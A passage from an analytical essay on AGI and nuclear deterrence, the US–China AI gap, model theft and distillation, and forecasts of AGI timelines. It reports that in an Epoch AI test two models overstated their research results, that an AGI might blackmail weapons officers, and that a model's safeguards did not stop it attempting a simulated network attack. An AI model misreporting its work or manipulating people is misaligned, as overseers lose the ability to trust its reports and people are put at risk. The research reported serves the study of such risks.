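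Here too, the attacker can't rehearse on the real target. To prepare, it would probably need lasting access to the enemy's most closely guarded networks. If the enemy noticed the intrusion, it might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. Pimpale, who is otherwise optimistic about what AI could do for an attacker, thinks outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely. But an attacker might still delay a warning or make officials doubt it.

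Fearon proposes disconnecting these systems more thoroughly from outside networks. For orders that must travel by radio, he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. The tables would still work if AI broke the encryption, which seems less remote since the cryptographic discoveries announced in December 2026. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons have no network connection, and that the technology needed to explode a warhead dates from the 1940s.

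Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation, and could even trigger it. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch its missiles if the leadership was dead.

This reply is weakest against an AGI that manipulates people. Fearon imagines one that can brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons, or the country's leaders, and admits he isn't sure what anyone could do about it. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. However, blackmailing a few officers is much easier than mind control, and states have done it for centuries. Rules that require several people to agree would help, unless the attacker could reach all of them.

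### If the attacker moves faster than the defender

All these countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI produces military advantages faster than the threatened states adapt. If it does, a deterrent could be safe in the long run and still be dangerously vulnerable for a year or two.

Something like this happened from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the Navy never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, which also included land-based missiles.

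How much warning the defender gets depends on what the attacker has to build. The table sorts the main methods by whether the defender could detect them in advance.

| Attacker's method | What a rival could see in advance | Replies available quickly | Replies that take years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better analysis of existing images and signals | Almost nothing | More movement, netting, simple decoys | New types of launcher |
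| Ocean-wide search for submarines | Satellites, sensors and drones in large numbers | Patrols in protected waters, jamming, false sounds | Quieter or more numerous submarines |
| Missile defence of a whole country | Factories, test flights, interceptors in orbit | More decoys, higher alert | New missiles and underwater weapons |
| Cyberattack on command systems | Perhaps nothing | Printed codes, sealed orders, disconnected networks | Replacement of old computers |

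A state that quickly took the lead in AI would be most dangerous where it needed little new hardware. A software update could make old satellite images much more useful overnight for finding mobile launchers, which existing missiles could then destroy. Rivals' satellites could not detect the improvement. Ocean sensors and interceptors would have to be manufactured, and Binder estimates that even in an automated economy, factories would need several years to expand enough. The replies are therefore stronger for submarines and missile defence than for mobile launchers and command systems. A state that relied mostly on mobile launchers would have more reason to worry than one with submarines at sea.

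The leader would also face delays, because it would have to test the new system, rewrite its plans and persuade a president to act on the results. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100 percent certainty. The defender can put up netting or print code tables without waiting for certainty.

Pimpale argues that a lagging state would eventually run out of money for countermeasures. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side adding missiles wins easily. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the side building defences would win. But that would be a hundredfold fall in price, and Pimpale's general forecast is a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, before counting decoys.

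Even a tenfold fall in rocket costs looks difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the original total, and would have to become another three to five times cheaper. AI could reduce some production costs, because suppliers also spend a lot on research and testing. Pimpale's example is a satellite navigation instrument that sells for over $100,000 and may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But fuel, metal and factory work would not become cheaper at the same rate.

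None of this rules out an invention that nobody can foresee. Fearon says people can't usefully discuss policy if they are free to imagine AGI having any power that physics allows. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They are right, which is a good reason not to treat deterrence as guaranteed. But their point doesn't support Aschenbrenner's more specific claim that a lead of months or a few years would be enough to defeat it.

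### The odds of destroying 200 launchers

Some arithmetic makes the attacker's problem clearer. Suppose the defender has 200 launchers, and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one. If each success or failure is independent of the others, then

chance that none survives = (chance of destroying each launcher)²⁰⁰

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
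|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than 1 in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.974% | 0.05 | 95% |

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers would still probably face retaliation, because at least one launcher would be likely to survive. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, a 95 percent chance of destroying all 200 requires a success rate of about 99.97 percent against each, or one failure in roughly 3,900 attempts.

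Other defences can make up part of the difference. If each launcher has one missile and the attacker can shoot down 90 percent of the missiles that survive, the 13 percent rises to 82 percent. Several improvements that are each far from perfect could therefore be more dangerous together than any one of them alone.

The result also depends on how much damage the attacker will accept. An attacker with a 99 percent success rate can be about 95 percent confident that no more than four launchers survive. Many academics think this makes little difference, since even a few missiles would cause a catastrophe that no sane government would risk. But American policy has long been to limit damage in a nuclear war, and on that view losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who holds that view would need much less help from AI to consider an attack acceptable.

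The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose the average success rate is still 99 percent, but every failure has the same cause, such as a leak that prompts the defender to hide all 200 launchers. The attacker then destroys all of them 99 percent of the time and none of them 1 percent of the time. An average of two launchers still survive, but the chance of destroying all 200 rises from 13 percent to 99 percent. The long list of possible failures is therefore less reassuring if they tend to happen together.

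But if its weapons all failed together, the attacker would face 200 launchers instead of one or two. It couldn't measure that risk by testing its weapons one at a time. If there was a 20 percent chance that its AI had a blind spot that would ruin the whole attack, its chance of complete success could not exceed 80 percent, however good each missile was. Firing two missiles at every target would not help if the AI sent both to the same decoy.

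A shared failure among the defender's forces helps the attacker. In the earlier example with 99 percent and independent failures, the attacker had a 13 percent chance of escaping retaliation. If all the launchers wait for orders over one network, and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of silencing that network for long enough to find the survivors, its chance of escaping retaliation rises to 57 percent. The defender can remove this weakness by giving some crews sealed orders or by using several networks with different software. Adding 200 launchers on the same network would protect the defender less, because the attacker would still have at least an even chance of escaping retaliation.

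### Real and feared first-strike ability

Fearon doubts that a leader would launch a planned nuclear attack just because AI had improved the odds. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, and never used them to disarm it. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Kreps and colleagues discuss the same problem, drawing on a chapter by Karl Mueller in the volume they edited. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right.

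An attacker with a 13 percent chance of complete success would almost certainly hold back. But the defender knows only that its rival has better AI than last year, and it may act as if the attacker's chance were much higher.

Pimpale expects such fears to have effects long before anyone builds the satellites or interceptors. Governments might enlarge their arsenals, give themselves less time to decide, and plan to launch on a warning instead of waiting for an explosion. Some might attack a rival's AI industry. Several measures that protect a deterrent also make accidents more likely. Launchers that drive faster crash more often. A government that fears an AI-assisted assassination of its president may let more officers launch on their own authority, and one that fears losing its communications may build something like Dead Hand.

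A country that led in AI would find it difficult to reassure a rival, even if it had no wish to attack. To prove that its AI couldn't find the rival's submarines, it would have to reveal what its sensors could detect, and the rival could use that information to hide them better. It would also have to show that next year's AI couldn't find them either, which its own engineers might not be able to predict. The rival could therefore put its missiles on high alert even if its submarines were safe, and then have only minutes to decide whether a warning was false.

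## How long one country could keep a lead

A country with the best AI model still has to buy it, connect it to its weapons, test the result and train people to use it. Meanwhile, its rivals develop models of their own or copy the leader's. How long its armed forces stay ahead depends on the lead in models and on how quickly each side puts a new model to military use:

military lead = model lead + (rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time)

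Suppose American developers reach some useful ability seven months before Chinese ones, which is about the average gap since 2023. If both armed forces take two years to adopt it, the American forces can use it seven months sooner. If the American forces take three years and the Chinese two, China can use it five months sooner. These adoption times are illustrative, but armed forces often take years to adopt new equipment, so a modest difference in adoption time can outweigh a lead of a few months in developing models.

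### From a better model to a better army

In the 1930s Britain, Germany, the United States and several other countries developed radar in secret at about the same time. By 1940 German sets were in some ways better than British ones. But Britain had connected its radar stations by telephone to control rooms that told fighter pilots where to fly, so they could meet German raids instead of patrolling in search of them.

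Horowitz explains such cases by arguing that an invention spreads slowly if it is expensive and armed forces must reorganise to use it, and that the few countries that manage the change keep their advantage for longer. A lead in adoption can therefore last far longer than a lead in invention. Britain had the first true aircraft carrier in 1918, but the American navy learned to use carriers better and has led in them since the Second World War.

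The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies. He thinks the United States overtook Britain around 1900 more by training large numbers of engineers to use new machines in many industries than by inventing them. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Ding and Allan Dafoe for their view that rivals could keep up with gradual military gains from AI.

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, also argues that AGI would not automatically turn into national power. His August 2026 CNAS paper, *Superpowers and AGI*, sets out five mechanisms by which the United States or China might gain or lose power, and divides the competition into four phases. On this view, a country could reach AGI first and still lose ground later.

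It's unclear whether the United States or China would adopt AGI faster. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies care less about AGI than about cheaper models, wider adoption and AI in physical machines, partly because they are short of chips and capital. Ferguson's *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) describes the American military as increasingly crippled by obsolescence and compares it to Russia's. At RAND, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) conclude more mildly that American forces might have to change important parts of how they operate to exploit AI. But the United States has already used AI to select targets in a large war, while China has not fought a major war since 1979.

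Slow adoption could be especially harmful for equipment with a long life. OpenAI imagines AI making research on underwater sensors ten times faster from 2030. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of progress at the old rate. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but the science would already be fifty years ahead of what the submarine's designers had expected by the time it retired. The example covers only research, not the slower work of building the sensors.

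Adoption time matters least for weapons made only of software. An intelligence agency could use a better hacking model within days, so a country's lead in these weapons would be nearly the same as its lead in models.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Several organisations have estimated the lead in AI models. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, compared models' hacking skills. Some estimates compare "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which developers keep on their own computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the best closed ones are American.

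| Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models, April 2026 (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models at hacking, 2026 (British institute, in Clark) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

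The gap may have widened since. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing American limits on chip exports and a crackdown on copying.

How long a lead appears to last depends heavily on the test used to measure it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at programming the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the release as resetting the race overnight. A week later, the British and American testing centres reported that Kimi K3 was much weaker than the best American models at hacking, which presumably matters more to armed forces. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi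 K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

Small differences in score can also be misleading. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, down from 17 percent in 2023. If the leader scores about 1,500, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and users prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time. That preference does not show how many months behind the other model is, or whether it could plan an air campaign.

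Even the estimates in months depend partly on which American model is used for comparison. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in capability. In the British comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between two American models released about three months apart, so the estimated gap changes by that much depending on which one is treated as its equal.

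All of these comparisons use released models. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the weaknesses in internet cryptography, so a government with access to those models might have a longer lead than the table suggests. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

### Copying, theft and open release

The cheapest way to catch up is to distill another company's model, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Developers often use distillation legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models.

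CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In one case, a network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so that when Anthropic closed one, the others could continue. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its questions to the new model within 24 hours.

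The exchanges contained an estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If the three companies shared them equally, each got 8 to 21 times as much text as DeepSeek is thought to have used in the stage of training that taught its R1 model to imitate good solutions. That is a large difference, but CNAS exaggerates its own figures by calling it "orders of magnitude".

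Nobody outside the companies knows how much this helped. To find out, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The Free Press (2026) credits Chinese progress partly to real ingenuity, and an essay from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the accusations as a sign of American unease about that progress. These accounts are compatible, since an able developer can still save time by copying.

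Distillation can help a rival catch up sooner, but it is unlikely to put the rival ahead by itself, and it can't begin until the rival can query the leader's model. Elbaum therefore suggests that companies give the Pentagon exclusive use of important new models before releasing them. Each month of exclusive use would lengthen the lead by up to a month, but the companies would have to wait longer to sell their best products.

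A spy who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gets the whole model instead of an imitation. The file would fit on a few hard drives. Soviet spies stole plans from the American atomic bomb project in the 1940s. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but it still had to build reactors and factories, while a stolen model needs only computers to run on. Still, a country with a tenth as many suitable chips could run only about a tenth as many copies, and CNAS describes China's shortage of computing power as large and growing. Stokes's advice includes preparing to copy or steal a rival's AGI, which would make sense for whichever country came second.

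If a company publishes a model's weights, a foreign army doesn't need to steal them. At present, publishing weights would reduce a Chinese lead more than an American one, because Chinese companies publish their best models and the leading American companies mostly don't.

A government that prevented all theft and copying would still face rivals who made the same discovery themselves, as several countries did with radar. The two American companies that found weaknesses in internet cryptography did so separately and at nearly the same time. For similar reasons, Gubrud expected several powers to reach advanced AI at about the same time. News that something is possible also helps rivals, who no longer have to wonder whether to try.

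### If AI speeds up its own development

Aschenbrenner and others think an intelligence explosion would make a lead of months decisive. If the leader's AI makes research ten times faster, a seven-month lead is enough time to do research that would previously have taken almost six years.

| Lead in models | Research twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 3.3 years | 33 years |
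| 7 months | 1.2 years | 5.8 years | 58 years |
| 14 months | 2.3 years | 11.7 years | 117 years |

The three leads are the smallest, average and largest gaps that Epoch AI has measured between Chinese and American models. At the right-hand end of the table, the leader might have weapons that its rival could not understand. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, makes the stronger claim that whoever controlled superintelligence would dominate everyone without it.

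But the rival's research would speed up too when it reached the same stage. If it then progressed as fast as the leader had, it would have each of the leader's inventions seven months later. The leader would have to build and use its new weapons within those seven months. Even if its factories doubled their output every year, a seven-month head start would give it only about 1.5 times its rival's forces.

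A long lead is more likely if the rival speeds up less than the leader. Suppose AI makes the leader's research ten times faster but the rival's only five times faster, because the rival has fewer chips. Ten years of research at the old pace then takes the leader one year and the rival two. A seven-month gap at the start becomes 19 months by the end, and keeps growing. The leader could also lengthen the gap by sabotaging the rival's computers. So in an intelligence explosion, compute and the security of data centres may matter more than who starts first.

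Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief in Washington that the United States can secure a lasting lead through chips, data centres and research. At RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the country prepare to come second for a while. Their strategy, "AGI Rideout", is to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. It can succeed only if the leading country cannot win before those defences work.

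### Dangerous weapons in more hands

Copying and open release help rival states catch up with the leader, but they also make powerful AI available to people with no state behind them. Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, guesses that this wider access is a greater danger than conquest by a country that gets AGI first. Like Mitre, he expects AGI to put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, and he thinks it could also help them weaken governments by spreading distrust. States that consider using biological weapons have to fear retaliation and infection among their own people, but a small group may not. Fearon thinks that if anyone could make a deadly, highly infectious germ, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

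AI adds more to the danger when a group lacks knowledge than when it lacks materials. *AI and Cheap Weapons* gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed because it didn't understand what it was working with. AI could supply some of that understanding. It would help much less with nuclear weapons, which require large industrial plants. Fearon adds that a group that learned how to make a chemical or biological agent would still struggle to produce and deliver it in quantity, and that the authorities can detect large-scale production more easily.

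Cyberattacks need little besides knowledge and a computer. In tests, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected organisations. But a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and the British institute, quoted by The Decoder, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

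Fearon hopes that AGI would also be good at designing vaccines, and that the United States and China would see a common interest in keeping such weapons from small groups, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. He thinks it would be harder this time, because the AI that could design the weapons would also have enormous peaceful uses.

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, governments have about that long to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears. Software companies can often fix a known flaw in that time. Vaccines take longer. Regulators approved the first one against Covid-19 nearly eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. AI might shorten the design work, but researchers would still have to wait to see how trial participants' bodies respond.

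## When general AI was expected, and when it is expected now

For most of the debate about AGI and war, even people who took AGI seriously expected it to be decades away. They based that estimate first on the growth of computer power and later on surveys of AI researchers. In November 2026 several forecasters moved their expected dates for AGI to 2027 or 2028, mainly because of a report that AI was already speeding up AI development.

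### The growth of computer power

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early estimate in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did similar work, such as detecting edges and movement. He estimated the computing needed for the retina's work and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave about 10 trillion calculations a second. He also plotted how much computing a dollar had bought since 1900 and found that it had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years. If that continued, a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030.

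These dates depend little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Computing that grows a thousandfold in twenty years doubles about every two years, so if matching the brain takes ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the dates are less than seven years later.

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Gubrud relied on this extrapolation, citing Moravec for the claim that computers would match human brains at the same cost "within a few decades". He expected a fully automated war machine to follow at some point, even without nanotechnology. But he doubted that AI would pass through a stage when it was simply equal to a person. He thought it would develop in varied and unexpected forms. If so, there may be no single date to predict.

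Moravec was too cautious about hardware. By 2017, a $699 graphics card could do more than 10 trillion simple calculations a second, 13 years before he expected a personal computer to reach that speed. But nobody knew how to make it think like a person. Moravec had predicted when the hardware would be ready and expected the software to be ready at the same time.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 549 people when AI would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The 170 who replied gave a median date of 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. About two-thirds of them had attended either a conference on AGI or one on the philosophy of AI, and people who go to such conferences may expect AGI sooner than their colleagues. The 29 respondents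 from a list of the most cited AI authors gave a median of 2050 for the 50 percent chance.

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, then ran a series of larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a separate question, they asked when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

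| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each researcher gave either three dates for fixed probabilities or three probabilities for fixed dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average probability reached 50 percent. Researchers asked for probabilities expected AI later than those asked for dates.

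The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, it moved 13 years earlier, and the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24. The date by which they expected AI to be able to do every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The most likely reason is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months after the 2022 survey. Many researchers had presumably not expected a program that could write essays and computer code on request.

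The 69-year gap between the two answers in 2023 is harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. However, each researcher was randomly assigned only one of the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. The question about every occupation also followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon probably thinks of physical skill and dealing with frightened patients, while "every task" may bring to mind a list of computer tests. Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what caused the gap.

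A writer can therefore cite either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey. Rendall and colleagues use the earlier date. They also cite the finding that more than half of respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. On that view, the first AGI matters less than what happens in the few years after it.

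### How well recent forecasts have done

A newer survey, from December 2024, reached more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Anthropic's AI, guided by one of the company's mathematicians, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026, about 28 years before that date. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

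Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and most of what they expected in six months took between six and 18. Todd also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 percent by September.

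This is good evidence that dates from old surveys are too late, but 18 months is a short record. Earlier enthusiasts made the opposite mistake. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Forecasters also predicted AI's effects much more accurately than its abilities. Most expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and Todd writes that they were right. Military planners should probably give this more weight than the mathematics scores, because armies, like companies, have to adopt AI before it changes what they can do.

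### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. When they published it, Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. A forecast's median can fall after its most likely year when the forecast has a long tail of later dates.

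The group's dates have since moved in both directions. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers, was late 2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, partly because they now thought the length of programming task AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to manage from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. The new doubling time came from data, but the shorter task requirement was a judgement on which forecasters could reasonably differ.

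In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had hardly changed and that better methods made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later they changed their minds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use two milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
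- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

All the forecasters in the update now expect the first milestone in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only an even chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that the second milestone will arrive before 2028.

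Neither milestone is quite AGI. A superhuman AI researcher could excel at training models but be unable to plan a harbour blockade. Top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the best experts, while AGI only has to match a capable person, so AGI should arrive no later than top-expert-dominating AI and possibly well before it.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not always as far.

| Forecaster | What the forecast dates | Forecast in November 2026 |
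|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had previously expected superhuman AI in 2031. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, worries that some people are overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. But he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also reports a change of view by Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI.

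The forecasters discuss the same evidence and read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker support than independent agreement would be.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Most of these changes followed one report. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR examined test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain this. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

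The estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Ten years of progress at the old pace would take five years at double speed, but nine years at 1.1 times and about three and a half at 2.9 times. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

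Anthropic's own statements support this. The company has promised to take extra precautions if progress reaches twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes a recent stock market filing in which the company warns that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She also says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

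Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extend several trends to estimate when there will be a superhuman AI researcher. Their simplest projection, in which progress continues at its recent pace without speeding up further, still gives a date by the end of 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

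That last date deserves the least weight. In August, even the version of the model with the earliest dates gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The February date therefore comes from a small, unusual part of the model's predictions, and the model's makers are still unsure why the rest were wrong. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, but they rely mostly on reports from inside AI companies.

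AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as an animation or an architectural drawing, at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, according to the company's announcement of the model.

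That is about four doublings in 13 months. The score can double only once more before it nears 100 percent, so it will soon stop being useful for estimating dates. It also varies a great deal between models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent in the same announcement. Freelance projects of this kind have a clear brief and a file to deliver at the end, unlike running a shipyard, which is closer to what Gubrud had in mind.

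### Evidence for slower progress

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings and then came to doubt them. One of his objections is that METR ruled out the computing power used to train the final model as the main cause, but not the computing power researchers use for experiments. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the computing power available for experiments, relative to its usual trend, would make overall progress 1.24 times faster with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks a company whose researchers became more productive would naturally give them more computing power.

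Extra computing probably explains some of the acceleration, but not most of it. If the rate of progress has doubled and extra computing contributed a factor of 1.24, other causes must account for the remaining factor of about 1.6.

Tadepalli's objection to the staff surveys is more damaging. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic employees reported how much the latest model sped up their own work, and by October 2026 the figure was 12 times. Tadepalli calculates that even if the speed-up were only sevenfold, Anthropic should rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up about 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the newest models. He calculates that this answer implies the models speed up researchers' work only about 1.3 times, and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times.

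However, OpenAI's researchers were comparing the newest models with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The true figure probably lies between the results of the two companies' surveys, as Tadepalli expects.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI directly tested AI's ability to do research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent methods.

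Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's. A company can move much faster if AI writes its code and runs its experiments while people choose what to try. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to choose the experiments too, and Epoch AI tested that ability. So METR's report is better evidence about the speed of research with people in charge than about how soon a company could do without them. If AI never learned to choose good experiments, human judgement would limit progress much as flight tests limit missile programmes.

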